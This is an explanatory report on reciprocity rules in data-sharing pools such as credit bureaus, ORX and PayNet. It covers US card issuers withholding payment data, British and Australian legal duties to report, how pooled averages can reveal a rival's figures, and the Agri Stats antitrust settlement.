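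Researchers used the 2003 files to estimate how a person's score would change if an issuer supplied one missing limit. Scores rose for about two-thirds of people, by an average of around six points, and almost never fell. Among people with scores below 660, three-quarters gained, by an average of 13 points. A six-point gain seldom changes the outcome of an application, but a 13-point gain could matter to someone just below a lender's cut-off.

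The bureaus could spot a blank credit limit field without an audit, but getting issuers to fill it in was hard. Lenders rarely shared limits in the 1990s. According to Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, the bureaus threatened to restrict access to any of their data for lenders that withheld limits, regulators also applied pressure, and most lenders were sharing limits by the early 2000s. The threat amounted to a give-to-get rule for a single field. It may well have worked, but its effect can't be separated from that of the regulators' pressure.

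A few lenders did not report credit limits until the law changed. Chicago Booth's *Why Your Credit Report Stopped Showing Your Card Payments* dates the legal requirement to 2010, and Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad found that a small group of lenders began reporting limits in November 2011. To study the effects, the researchers followed 1.09 million consumers and calculated how far each one's true limits exceeded what other lenders could already have inferred, as a share of the true limits. The average was 17%. The customer in the example would be at 75% if they had no other card.

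Going from 0% to 100% on this measure raised a consumer's credit score by about 22 points after one quarter. It also cut the number of new cards opened with the lenders that had withheld limits by 52% and raised the number opened with other lenders by 46%. For a consumer at the average of 17%, that implies a score about 4 points higher and about 8% more new cards from other lenders. Withholding limits had kept customers away from competitors, which was presumably why the lenders did it.

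### Leaving out payment amounts

The second field distinguishes customers who look identical from their balances alone. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's balance | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Amount paid | $2,000 | $50 |
| Debt carried over | $0 | $1,950 |
| New spending and charges | $2,000 | $50 |
| This month's balance | $2,000 | $2,000 |

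Customer A spends heavily, which earns the issuer fees from shops, and never pays interest. Customer B pays interest but hardly uses the card. A rival issuer wants to send them different offers, but it can't tell them apart without knowing how much each one pays.

For years, most issuers reported payment amounts and few rivals used them. A lender that wanted to calculate spending had to buy at least twelve monthly archives, store them and accept some legal risk. In 2013 TransUnion launched Trended Data, which did the calculation for its customers, and Equifax and Experian had similar products by 2015. Any lender could buy the results and use them to target big spenders, whether or not it reported its own customers' payments.

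Issuers responded by removing actual payment amounts from the data they shared. The share of credit card accounts that showed an actual payment amount fell from 89.1% in November 2013 to 35.8% in December 2022, with most of the drop coming by 2015. Over the same period, the share rose from 79% to 98% for car loans and from 84% to nearly 100% for mortgages. Relative to car loans, the credit card share fell by an estimated 51 percentage points between 2012 and 2015. The standard error is large, at 15 points, because a handful of very large issuers account for most of the change.

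The public explanation came much later, in *Payment Amount Furnishing & Consumer Reporting* (Herman, Kaplan and Mueller, 2020), a study of a sample of about five million credit records for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Nearly all the largest issuers reported payment amounts either for more than 95% of their accounts or for fewer than 5%, so the gaps were due to company decisions rather than patchy data. Issuers still reported balances and limits as usual. The share of store cards with reported payment amounts had also begun to fall, from 95% in 2015 to 71% in 2020.

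The CFPB then wrote to the chief executives of the biggest issuers to say that the practice could harm consumers. It asked whether they had ever reported payment amounts and, if they had stopped, why. The answers, which it summarised in 2023, showed that one large issuer had stopped first and others had soon followed. According to the CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, a few issuers said they didn't want to be at a "competitive disadvantage" by supplying data that their rivals had stopped supplying. The regulator didn't investigate whether they had colluded.

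**The issuers that stopped reporting payment histories had more valuable customers to protect.** Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad compared them with issuers that kept reporting, after adjusting for customers' credit scores. Customers of the issuers that stopped spent 31% more on their cards in 2012 and had held them for an average of 98 months, compared with 71. Payment histories were also unusually useful for finding such customers. With them, a model could predict 61% of the variation in a card's net fee income over the following year, compared with 40% without them. They barely improved predictions of profit for car loans and unsecured personal loans, which helps explain why lenders kept reporting them for those loans.

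Rivals seem to have used the data while they had it. Trended Data contained more about consumers who kept most of their card balances with issuers that reported payments. Having all of one's balances with those issuers, rather than none, raised the chance of opening a new card in the last quarter of 2013 by 0.42 percentage points, from a base of 3.22% a quarter. The effect faded after two years, as the payment data disappeared.

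Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad doubt that issuers simply failed to coordinate on reporting that would have left them all better off. At least two large issuers had never reported payments, even before Trended Data, and an industry body that coordinates the reporting of many other fields couldn't bring this one back. They argue that withholding had become the better choice for an issuer with many big spenders, whatever the others did. Still, the answers about competitive disadvantage suggest that some issuers stopped because others had. Both could be true if the issuers with most to lose leave first, which makes the data less useful to the rest and gives the next group less reason to stay. This would be the reverse of the cascade in the earlier tipping-point example.

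### Why counting accounts didn't protect the field

Regulation and the industry's own terms require a US lender that reports an account to include certain fields, such as the balance, whether the customer is behind, the scheduled payment and the credit limit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues findings on suppression of actual payment data* (2023) notes that federal guidelines expressly require credit limits but not actual payment amounts. An issuer could therefore leave the actual payment amount out of every account and still meet the requirements.

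A give-to-get rule that counted accounts would have had the same gap. An issuer that reported all ten million of its cards would pass a completeness test even if none of the records showed what the customer had paid. To close the gap, the operator would have to list the fields that make a record complete. Few people in 2012 would have thought the payment amount worth protecting, so the operator would also have to update the list whenever a new product made an old field more valuable.

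The other remedy is to match field by field, as the British rules do with overdraft limits, so that a member sees a field only if it supplies that field. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals' payment data are worth 4 to each of two issuers, C and D. C would lose 3 by revealing its own payment data, and D would lose 6 because it has more big spenders.

| Issuer | Reports payments | Withholds, without matching | Withholds, with matching |
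|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Both members withhold until matching gives C a reason to report, since it then gains 1 by reporting and 0 by withholding. D still withholds, but it no longer gets 4 without reporting. However, D's customers may be the ones C most wants to find. If D's absence cuts the value of the pooled payment data from 4 to 2, C would lose 1 by reporting, so it stops too. Field matching prevents free-riding on a field, but it can't make a member share data that is worth more to it kept secret.

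Matching also has to cover whatever the operator calculates from a field that a member withholds. The British concession on overdraft limits, which lets a bank use scores built on a field it withholds, would not have worked in the American case, because Trended Data's measures of spending and debt were calculated from payment amounts. If the rule had restricted only the raw amounts, issuers could have withheld them and still bought the product.

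Nobody has tested field matching on payment amounts in the United States. One issuer that used to report them told the CFPB that it might do so again if access were "give-to-get". But people in the industry told Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad that the bureaus were unwilling, because such terms would shrink the market for Trended Data and set a precedent for other products. A bureau that makes money by selling to as many lenders as possible has to give up sales now to protect its supply of data later. There was also no sign that all the large issuers would have resumed reporting if the bureaus had agreed. In Britain, it is unclear whether losing access to other banks' overdraft limits has persuaded any bank to share its own.

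TransUnion launched Trended Data in two other countries, Canada in 2015 and the UK in 2019, and neither launch led card issuers to stop reporting payments. The UK has a reciprocity rule, but it also restricts the use of shared data for marketing and caps the fees issuers earn when customers spend. Any of these could explain why issuers kept reporting there. Canada is more informative because it has no reciprocity rule. Lenders there can use bureau data to choose which areas to target with card offers, but not which individuals. Two countries can't settle the question, but the Canadian case suggests that limiting how members use a sensitive field can keep them reporting it even without a give-to-get rule.

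### Why the bureaus didn't threaten exclusion again

In the 1990s, the bureaus threatened to cut off lenders that withheld credit limits. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad understood from people in the industry that the same threat would not be credible against lenders that withhold payment amounts.

The size of the issuers is probably part of the reason. The six largest, none of which reports payment amounts, held 69% of US card balances in 2021. A bureau that cut them off to recover this one field would lose six of its biggest customers and risk losing most of its card data, because they might well stop reporting balances and limits too. An issuer could also move its business to another bureau unless all three bureaus acted together.

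A smaller penalty would be more believable. If an issuer that withheld payment data lost access only to Trended Data, the bureau would give up some sales but keep the issuer's other business and data. The issuer would also lose the data it had been using without contributing to it. But as the example with C and D shows, a penalty small enough for a bureau to impose may be too small to change the decisions of the issuers that matter most.

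Regulators also had limited tools. Consumer Finance Monitor read the CFPB as suggesting that suppressing payment data might be an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice, although no rule required issuers to report the data. The CFPB said it would brief other regulators and law enforcement agencies on its findings, and it has since archived the analysis. None of the six issuers had said when it would start reporting, and some said they didn't intend to. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad's figures show no recovery in reporting up to December 2022.

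They favour a legal requirement to report payment amounts, and the evidence on credit limits supports them on competition. Once the last lenders had to reveal limits, their customers took more cards from rivals. But a credit limit mostly shows that a customer is safer than they looked, while a payment amount also shows how profitable they are, so requiring lenders to report it might have different effects on the offers people receive.

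### Altering records before sharing them

False entries are harder to spot than blank fields, because they look like any other entry. Judgements are especially easy to falsify. Some credit registries collect each bank's own rating of a borrower, and a bank that has to share its ratings has a reason to mark down its best customers. Suppose a bank rates borrowers from 1 (safest) to 5, and a bakery deserves a 1 but the bank reports a 3. Other banks will offer the bakery a higher interest rate or turn it away, while the first bank, which knows the true rating, can keep lending on the old terms.

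A bank may want to report too good a rating for a struggling customer that also borrows elsewhere. If it truthfully reports a 5, the other banks could demand their money back, and the customer might then default on everyone. Reporting a better rating of 3 gives the bank time to reduce its own loan first.

Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2017) documented banks manipulating the ratings they shared through Argentina's credit registry. Sharing was compulsory, which probably made the problem worse. A bank with valuable private knowledge can stay out of a voluntary pool. Under a compulsory registry it has to share, but it still has a reason to keep that knowledge secret, so it may supply ratings that are less informative than they look.

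PayNet, the US equipment finance bureau, dealt with this risk partly by collecting contracts and payment records instead of lenders' opinions of their borrowers. As Liberti and colleagues describe, it calculated its own credit score and probability of default for each borrower. To make a good customer look risky, a lender could therefore not just change a rating, but would have had to invent late payments in its own systems and get them past PayNet's cross-checks.

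Direct extraction could technically have prevented the loss of payment amounts too. An issuer has to record what customers pay, so a bureau that read the issuer's systems could have taken that field. But extraction requires the lender's consent. PayNet made extraction a condition of joining when its service was new and no lender had an established position to protect. The consumer bureaus would have had to impose it on issuers that were already withholding payment amounts and could refuse.

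A pool that needs its members' judgements can compare them with what happens later. Suppose a bank rates 200 borrowers as grade 3, where the average default rate across all banks is 4% a year. The pool would expect 8 defaults a year. If half of those borrowers really belong in grade 1, with a default rate of 1%, it should expect only 5. But an honest bank would have 5 defaults or fewer in about one year in five by chance, so the operator would need several years of results before it could accuse anyone, and by then the bank would have kept its customers. The comparison is also less useful for finding inflated ratings if the bank gets its money back before the borrower defaults.

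No count of falsified records shows how much PayNet's approach helped. The lenders with the most to hide may also have stayed out of PayNet, which would make its members look more honest than lenders in a compulsory registry even if the checks had no effect.

### Joining, copying and leaving

A firm could also join a pool, contribute once, copy everything and leave. How tempting this is depends on how quickly the data go out of date. Copied credit bureau files would be of little use for judging applicants a year later, because the borrowers would have taken out and repaid other loans. Loss records stay useful much longer. If the roughly 1.29 million events in ORX's banking database had accumulated evenly since 2002, a year's new events would make up about 4% of the total. A bank that copied the database and left would have most of what it needed for some time, without having to report every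 quarter.

No public case of a member doing this seems to exist, so the evidence consists of the precautions that pools take.

Liberti and colleagues point out that PayNet's ban on bulk downloads stops a lender from joining, copying every file and quitting. A lender could still get files one at a time, but only for applicants and existing clients, and it would have to pay for each one.

The same restriction reduces the fear that drove the card issuers to withhold payment data. PayNet's members can't search the files by industry, location or type of equipment, so a lender can't get a list of reliable hauliers in Ohio and send them all an offer. It has to know which borrower it wants to look up. The US consumer bureaus, by contrast, sell lists of people who meet a lender's criteria, and Trended Data made those lists much better for identifying a rival's most profitable customers.

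ORX can't ration its data this way, because banks need a large set of losses to build a model. ORX can't easily stop a member from keeping the data it has received, but under the 2012 rules by Laycock, ORX also keeps the data the member gave.

That rule makes it less attractive for a member to copy the pool's data and leave, although deterrence isn't among the stated reasons for it. A bank that contributed twenty years of loss records leaves them all behind, so up to that point the exchange is as fair as it was for everyone else. The rule protects the pool much less from a young bank that arrives with two years of records, receives everyone's history and leaves, because that bank gives up very little when the pool keeps its data.

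A member can also try to leave in part, by selling or closing the business with the embarrassing losses. Under ORX's rules, when a bank sells a business, the losses and income it has already reported for that business stay in its submissions. The bank must also report events that it recognises after deciding to sell, including some that come to light after the sale is complete. For example, if a fraud began before the sale and surfaces afterwards, and the seller has promised to compensate the buyer, the seller bears the loss and must report it. A bank that closes a business line can stop reporting on it only after making sure that no new losses can occur there.

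A pool of long-lasting records could go further and release its history in stages, for instance one past year of data for each quarter in which a new member reports. A bank that left after its first submission would then have received one year of the pool's history instead of more than twenty. But an honest newcomer would wait more than five years for the full set, and it might most need the rare events from the early years.

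## Newcomers, missing data and the move to legal duties to report

A pool can audit its members well and still have large gaps in its data, because it audits only the firms that have joined. Some firms cannot join because they have no data to give yet. Others stay out because their private data are worth more to them than anything they would get back. Britain and Australia have turned to legal duties to report to fill gaps that reciprocity left.

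### Small-business lenders with no current accounts

Suppose a café asks an online lender for £30,000. The café's bank has seen five years of its takings arrive in a current account, so it has a good idea of what the café can repay. The online lender doesn't offer current accounts, so it has no current account data to give, and under strict level matching it can't see anyone else's.

The British principles were supposed to distinguish between a lender that couldn't supply a type of data and one that wouldn't. According to HM Treasury's *The Small and Medium Sized Business (Credit Information) Regulations 2015* (2024), a lender that shared its whole loan book should have been able to see current account data in return. In practice it saw only warning flags, such as whether a business's declared income matched its account turnover or whether the business seemed to have too much debt. New lenders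 wanted the underlying figures so they wouldn't have to rely on a bureau's judgement.

The banks that held those figures had little reason to share them. The four largest were the main banks for more than 80% of small businesses. Late joiners came to PayNet partly because they were losing customers by staying out, but a pool without these four banks would have been too small for them to lose customers that way.

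The Commercial Credit Data Sharing scheme, in force since January 2016, requires nine designated banks to supply data on their small-business customers' current accounts, loans and corporate cards to four designated bureaus: Experian, Equifax, Creditsafe and Dun & Bradstreet. The bureaus must pass the data on to other lenders that ask for it and meet the conditions. The customer has to consent, and the scheme covers businesses with a turnover of up to £25 million.

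Lenders outside the designated group still face a give-to-get rule, but they can receive data before they give any. A new lender has 12 months to start sharing data, and it needs to share only data from after it first received any. The consumer principles allow three months, and ORX asks a new member for its full loss history.

HM Treasury concluded in 2024 that the scheme had met its aims. It cited research by Babina and colleagues, who estimated that the scheme raised the probability of a small business forming a new borrowing relationship by 25%. The new lenders were often non-banks, and the businesses paid less interest. Challenger and specialist banks made 59% of new bank lending to small businesses in 2023, up from an estimated 20% in 2016.

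The 25% estimate is better evidence than the change in market share. Open banking, which lets customers give other firms access to their account data, arrived in the same period, and the review attributes only part of the challengers' growth to the scheme. The government originally estimated the cost at £14 million, with £10.5 million falling on the banks and £3.5 million on the bureaus. It did not quantify the benefits.

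The scheme has also weakened as challengers take a larger share of lending, because the designated banks' records cover less of the market. Most of the other lenders that take part report to only one bureau and see only the data that bureau holds. A café may therefore apply to a lender whose bureau has no record of it, and the café cannot find out in advance which bureaus hold its data. The Treasury's first review reported in 2020 that one bureau had become dominant as a result, but the government took no action, partly because of the pandemic.

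HM Treasury's *Commercial Credit Data Sharing Consultation and Call for Evidence* (2025) invited views on reforms, including a standard data format for everyone in the scheme. A&O Shearman's *HMT response on commercial data sharing and the bank referral scheme* (2026) reports that the government now intends to extend designation beyond regulated banks when parliamentary time allows.

### Records that reach one bureau but not another

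Consumer lending has the same problem on a larger scale. The FCA produced the estimates given earlier by matching lists of the loan portfolios that each large bureau received in 2024 to its own figures for how many agreements each lender held. The full breakdown is below.

| Large bureaus the lender reports to | Outstanding agreements | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 177.6 million | 81% |
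| Two | 26.0 million | 12% |
| One | 11.4 million | 5% |
| None | 4.7 million | 2% |

Another 4.2 million agreements belong to lenders that report to all three bureaus but leave at least one without data on a particular product. The true gap is probably larger, because the figures exclude part of the buy-now-pay-later market and most peer-to-peer loans, which lenders generally don't share with all three bureaus.

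Coverage is best for mortgages, credit cards and overdrafts. It is patchier for buy-now-pay-later, loans to pay insurance premiums and high-cost short-term credit. When a new kind of lending appears, its providers sometimes report to only one or two bureaus, so someone with several buy-now-pay-later debts may look almost debt-free to a lender that checks a different one.

A lender that reports to one bureau has already revealed its records to every rival that uses that bureau, so secrecy can't be the main reason for these gaps. Industry guidance recommends reporting to all three bureaus, but reciprocity doesn't require it and lenders don't consistently do it.

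Large lenders suffer less from this than small ones because they are more likely to buy from several bureaus and have more records of their own to fall back on.

### The FCA's proposal

In February 2026, the FCA proposed designating Equifax, Experian and TransUnion and requiring lenders to report to them at least once a month.

The duty would apply to each agreement. Once a lender reported anything about a loan to one of the three bureaus, it would have to send all three everything it held on that loan, both positive and negative, within six broad categories:

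- identification
- account details
- credit obligations
- full repayment history
- defaults
- forbearance, such as an arrangement to pay less for a while

The examples listed under these headings include credit limits and payments made, the two fields that American card issuers withheld.

Lenders would also have to test their data before submitting it. They would have to correct any mistake they found at every bureau that had received it, by the next regular submission. When a borrower disputed an entry, the lender would normally have 14 days to answer the bureau's query. At present only the bureau has a legal deadline, of 28 days, and it may miss that deadline while waiting for the lender.

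A lender that started reporting after the rules took effect would have six months before it had to supply all three bureaus, so it could try one first. A lender could stop reporting if it gave the FCA two months' notice and, as far as practicable, stopped at all three bureaus at the same time.

A 2007 order already requires some firms that collect repayments at borrowers' homes to report to at least two of the three large bureaus, though the competition authority consulted in January 2026 on whether to drop it.

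The FCA closed its consultation on 1 May 2026 and appears not to have published final rules by early December. It plans to allow 12 months between publishing the rules and applying them, so the duty would start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### What reciprocity would still do

The proposed duty binds only lenders that choose to report, so it depends on reciprocity. If lenders could buy data without supplying any, as they can in the United States, a lender could escape the duty by ending its reporting and still look up every applicant. Under the British principles, a lender that stopped reporting would lose access to the data.

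The reciprocity principles would also still require a lender to contribute all the data available in a portfolio. The legal duty applies to individual agreements, so a lender could satisfy it while reporting half its card accounts to all three bureaus and the other half to none. The principles would also continue to cover energy and telephone companies, which contribute data but fall outside the FCA's rules.

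The duty would make reciprocity easier to enforce. A lender in a dispute with one bureau can now move its data and its business to another. Under the proposal, it couldn't withdraw its data from one designated bureau while still supplying the others, so threatening to leave would give it less leverage. A lender that already reported to all three could also change suppliers more easily, and more than a third of lenders answering an FCA survey said they would be more able or likely to switch.

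The FCA would limit how lenders and bureaus use the data only broadly, by requiring that the use promote responsible lending. It leaves the detailed rules on access and use to the Credit Information Governance Body, the successor to the steering committee. The new body is also responsible for industry work on a common data format, faster reporting and a simpler dispute process. The FCA considered letting it designate bureaus, but decided that an industry-led choice could create conflicts of interest.

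Smaller lenders have reservations about the new body. Donovan wrote *The Credit Information Governance Body (CIGB)* for the CCTA, a trade association that represents many of them. She says that the largest lenders and the bureaus have historically had heavy influence on governance, and that the cost of taking part must stay proportionate. If small lenders have to pay for the body but have little say in it, some may decide that bureau data are no longer worth the trouble.

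### Costs and benefits

The FCA puts the cost of its whole package at £15.6 million to set up and £5.6 million a year to run. Over ten years that comes to £63.4 million in present value at a 3.5% discount rate, or £80 million if more firms than expected have to change their systems. The reporting duty accounts for about £12.1 million of the set-up cost and £3.2 million of the annual cost. Most of the rest pays for checking data, resolving disputes, recording when borrowers have paid off court judgments, and reading the new rules.

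The FCA did not put a total value on the benefits, because lenders could respond to better data in different ways. Of the lenders surveyed, 45% said they would lend more if they could judge applicants better, about as many said their lending wouldn't change, and 10% said they would lend less. Most of the largest lenders expected their risk assessments to improve by less than 10%, since the bureaus' coverage is already high.

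However, the benefits don't have to be large to exceed the costs. The FCA values the harm to a household from falling into arrears at about £13,100. At that value, the package would cover the £63.4 million if it kept about 4,800 households out of arrears, or somewhat more if the benefits came late in the ten years. By comparison, three million adults missed a payment in the six months to May 2024. The calculation relies on a survey-based value for well-being and ignores the gains to people who could borrow for the first time and the losses to people lenders would newly turn away. Even so, the package is probably worth its cost.

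The costs are higher for small lenders relative to their size, though. About 275 lenders report to only one or two of the three bureaus. A small lender that reports to one would pay an estimated £33,000 to connect to the other two and £4,000 a year after that, while a large one would pay £110,000 and then £47,000 a year. The connection cost works out at £66 per agreement for a small lender with 500 agreements and 11p for a large lender with a million.

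Some small lenders might therefore stop reporting. The small lender's costs average £7,300 a year over ten years, before discounting. If access to bureau data is worth less than that to the lender, net of what it already spends, it would be better off withdrawing. The pool would then lose records that at least one bureau used to have. The FCA thinks this unlikely because lenders value the data highly. Almost none of the lenders it surveyed in October 2024 planned to stop sharing with a bureau in the next 18 months, but they had not yet seen the full proposal.

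**The FCA considered exempting small lenders.** Leaving out firms with fewer than 1,000 agreements would spare about a third of the firms that need to make changes, and the duty would still capture more than 99% of the missing agreements by number and 97% by value. The FCA decided against the exemption because these firms already have systems for reporting to a bureau, some would keep moving above and below the threshold, and borrowers expect all their debts to appear on their files. The FCA's own figures seem to support the exemption on cost alone. The best argument against the exemption is that a debt to a tiny lender can matter as much to the next lender as a debt to a bank.

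It also considered requiring every lender to report, which most respondents to an earlier consultation had preferred. That could have brought in about 1,150 more firms, most of them small, to capture the last 2% of agreements. If each paid the £33,000 estimated for a small lender with one existing connection, setting up would cost about £38 million, more than twice the set-up cost of the whole proposed package. These firms would probably pay more, because they have no reporting systems.

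Debt charities tend to give more weight to complete data than to lenders' costs. In its *Consultation Response Credit Information Market Study*, StepChange welcomes mandatory reporting because more consistent information would help prevent debt problems and support financial inclusion.

**A legal duty could also protect the established bureaus.** Callcredit, now part of TransUnion, entered the British market in 2000 and took seven years to make a profit, succeeding partly because several large lenders agreed to share data with it. A new bureau today would still have to persuade lenders one by one, while its three rivals received their data by law. The FCA replies that the three already have far better coverage than anyone else, and that it could designate others later. But it would take a bureau's existing coverage into account, and a new bureau may struggle to build coverage without being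 designated.

### Compelling the largest banks in Australia

Australia's privacy law barred lenders from sharing most positive data until March 2014. The industry then wrote a reciprocity code, the Principles of Reciprocity and Data Exchange, which the competition regulator authorised in 2015. Each lender that signed the code chose a tier of data, from negative data only to full repayment histories. It supplied that tier to every bureau it had an agreement with and could see the same tier in return. The code applied this level matching without requiring any lender to choose the highest tier.

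The four major banks held most of the country's consumer lending and were slow to share full data. In November 2017 the government announced that it would compel them to. Parliament didn't pass the legislation until February 2021, and by then the banks had begun supplying data. The law required the largest banks to supply data on half of their eligible accounts in the first year and the rest in the second, to the bureaus they had agreements with at the time of the announcement. Other lenders could still decide whether to join under the code.

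The banks acted before the law took effect, so the threat of compulsion may largely explain why they did. But they may also have expected the pool to become more useful as the others joined, and the order of events fits both explanations.

| Duty | Who must report | Where they must report | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK small-business scheme | Nine designated banks | Four designated bureaus | Whether other lenders join, and which bureaus they use |
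| FCA proposal for consumer credit | Any regulated lender that reports to a designated bureau | All three designated bureaus | Whether to report at all |
| Australian law of 2021 | The largest banks | Bureaus they had agreements with in November 2017 | Whether other lenders join, and at what tier |

The Australian law and the small-business scheme require the firms that lose most by sharing data to share it, and rely on reciprocity to attract the rest. Once the big banks' records are in the pool, a small lender has much more to gain by contributing its own. Neither law requires hundreds of small firms to build reporting systems, so both avoid most objections about proportionality.

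The FCA's proposal wouldn't work against a large lender determined to keep its records secret, because the lender could give notice and stop reporting. It suits British consumer credit because the big lenders there already share their records.

A legal duty to report is less effective at making lenders report carefully. Giannetti and colleagues found that banks manipulated the ratings they had to share through Argentina's compulsory registry. HM Treasury found a milder problem in the small-business scheme, where users had complained of inconsistent data by 2020. The banks and bureaus agreed standard templates, but some of the inconsistencies remained in 2024.

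## Anonymity and competition law in members-only pools

Competitors see the records that firms report, whether a rule rewards reporting or a law compels it. A bank that reports a €40 million fraud wants other banks to learn how the fraud worked without learning who lost the money. The pool's operator also has a legal reason to hide the source, because competition law forbids rivals to coordinate prices or output, and they can coordinate more easily when each can see what the others are doing.

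### How an average reveals a rival's figure

Removing names often isn't enough to hide a member's figures. Suppose banks A, B and C pool their fraud losses for the year, and the operator tells them only that the average was €20 million. The total must be €60 million. A lost €12 million, so it knows B and C lost €48 million between them. If C's annual report gives its loss as €8 million, A knows that B lost €40 million.

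A can estimate B's loss even without C's exact figure. If A thinks C lost between €5 million and €11 million, it can infer that B lost between €37 million and €43 million. A and C could also share their figures with each other and calculate B's loss exactly.

In a pool of n members, each member can subtract its own figure from the pooled total to get the total for the other n − 1. It then needs n − 2 of their figures to work out the last one, which means one figure in a pool of three and eight in a pool of ten. But a large pool gives little protection to a member whose figure is much larger than the rest. If the other nine banks in a pool of ten lost €100 million in total, and one of them lost €90 million of that, a member that attributes the whole sum to that bank will overestimate its loss by only 11%.

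A change in membership can also reveal a member's figure. Suppose five banks had an average loss of €20 million in 2025, or €100 million in total. A sixth bank joins and supplies its own 2025 loss, and the average rises to €25 million. The total is now €150 million, so every existing member can work out that the newcomer lost €50 million.

### How pools hide the source

ORX prevents this by adding new members' past losses in batches. Under Laycock's 2012 rules, it takes them in only during special data cycles, when at least four banks have history to submit. The same rule covers history that a member gains through a merger or acquisition. If four banks had joined the pool of five together and raised the average to €30 million, the existing members would have learned only that the newcomers lost €170 million between them. A bank that joins alone presumably has to wait for others before its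 history enters the pool.

ORX's members receive records of individual losses, so they might recognise a bank from the details of one event. If only two members trade shares in a particular country, a large share-trading loss there almost identifies the bank. ORX therefore reports each loss to members by region rather than by country, and makes the regions large enough to reduce the chance of identification. As a result, a bank that operates in one country can't separate losses there from losses in the rest of the region.

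Neither measure can disguise a loss that is already public. If a bank pays a widely reported €300 million settlement, other members will probably recognise the amount.

British credit scores raise a similar problem. If one bank's customers make up most of the sample behind a score, the score mostly reflects that bank's experience of who repays, and rivals can benefit from that experience by buying the score. This is probably why a lender that supplies 20% or more of the sample must consent. The *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* also acknowledge that a combined figure sometimes covers only one item. A person's total card limit is meant to hide the limit on each card, but it can't if the person has only one card.

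### When exchanging data breaks the law

An agreement between rivals to fix prices is illegal regardless of its effects, but courts usually judge an exchange of information between them by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. American lawyers call this test the rule of reason.

Suppose four chicken processors supply most of a region's supermarkets. One of them would like to charge 5% more but fears losing orders. If a weekly report shows that its prices are the lowest of the four, it can raise them with much less risk. If the report shows that a rival has cut production, it can cut its own instead of increasing production to make up the difference. Both responses raise prices without an explicit agreement.

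The risk that pooled figures will help firms coordinate is greatest when the figures are current, detailed and easy to attribute to particular firms, and when a few firms hold most of the market. A three-year-old national average is of little use to a processor, and forty processors would struggle to coordinate even with good data.

It also matters whether the pooled data covers costs or prices. The usual argument for benchmarking is that a firm has a reason to cut its costs when it learns they are above average, but learning that its prices are below average gives it a reason to raise them.

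The European Court of Justice applied similar tests to a Spanish credit bureau in the *Asnef-Equifax* case of 2006. It held that such a bureau doesn't, in principle, restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, users can't identify the lenders behind the records, and the conditions of access don't discriminate between lenders.

### The case against Agri Stats

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, runs a benchmarking service for chicken processors and used to cover pork and turkey. According to the Justice Department, it collected figures on prices, output and costs directly from processors' accounting systems, standardised them, and shared them with the processors in detailed reports and meetings. Like PayNet's direct extraction, this method gives a pool accurate data, but if the data are competitively sensitive, their accuracy also makes it easier for members to coordinate.

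The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, alleging that its weekly reports on prices and sales enabled anticompetitive practices in all three industries (Farm Policy News, *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing*, 2026). The government said processors used the sales reports to find opportunities to raise prices, and used reports on individual companies and plants to adjust their own output or prices. It also said Agri Stats and the processors refused to let restaurants, grocers and food distributors see the information. Minnesota, one of six states in the case, described the result as de facto price-fixing (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats*, 2026).

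Agri Stats defends its service as a way to cut costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the company's president, Eric Scholer, who credited it with helping to make the chicken industry more efficient and said its work would make chicken more affordable. Both accounts could be true, because the same reports could help a processor run its plants more cheaply and also charge more.

No court decided between them. The government, the states and the company settled on 7 May 2026, the month the trial was due to start. Under the proposed settlement, Agri Stats must:

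- stop supplying sales reports and non-public prices
- stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants
- offer most of the information it distributes to any interested US buyer, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- observe limits on how recent the data can be
- set up a compliance programme and report to a monitor whom the court approves

The settlement needs approval from a federal court in Minnesota after a 60-day public comment period. The court doesn't appear to have approved it by early December 2026.

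Critics think the terms are too weak. Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* (2026) reported warnings that the settlement would legalise price-fixing, and one antitrust lawyer predicted even higher meat prices.

Private lawsuits have run alongside the government's. In August 2026, after ten years of litigation, consumers asked a court for final approval of a separate settlement with Agri Stats. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) lists terms that would remove competitor-specific prices, some rankings of participants, and market forecasts. Rankings are a standard feature of benchmarking, and they show a processor directly whether it charges less than its rivals. In November, a federal judge in Illinois gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers, according to *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing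 Settlements* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### What happened to the safe harbour

American firms used to have a published standard for exchanging data safely. In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a policy statement for health care, known as Statement 6. It said the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data that met these conditions:

- a third party managed the survey
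- the data were more than three months old
- at least five firms contributed to each statistic
- no firm accounted for more than 25% of a statistic by weight
- nobody could identify a particular firm's figures from the results

These conditions deal with most of the problems in the earlier bank examples. If a member of a five-firm pool subtracts its own figure, it is left with a total for four others. ORX uses the same number for its batches of history, and the hotel benchmarking firm STR uses it for its comparison sets. The 25% limit protects a firm that is much larger than the rest.

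Firms in other industries relied on the statement too. But the Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, calling the old guidance too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Firms lost the assurance that the agencies wouldn't challenge exchanges that met the old conditions, though the withdrawals didn't make those exchanges illegal.

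The agencies are now writing new guidelines and asked for public comments in February 2026. Most of the respondents cited here want safe harbours back. In *The Prompt* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts published in July by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, one expert said that many lawyers had relied on Statement 6 for nearly three decades. Another wanted standards that help firms judge their risk, without fixed numbers for how many competitors may take part or how old the data must be.

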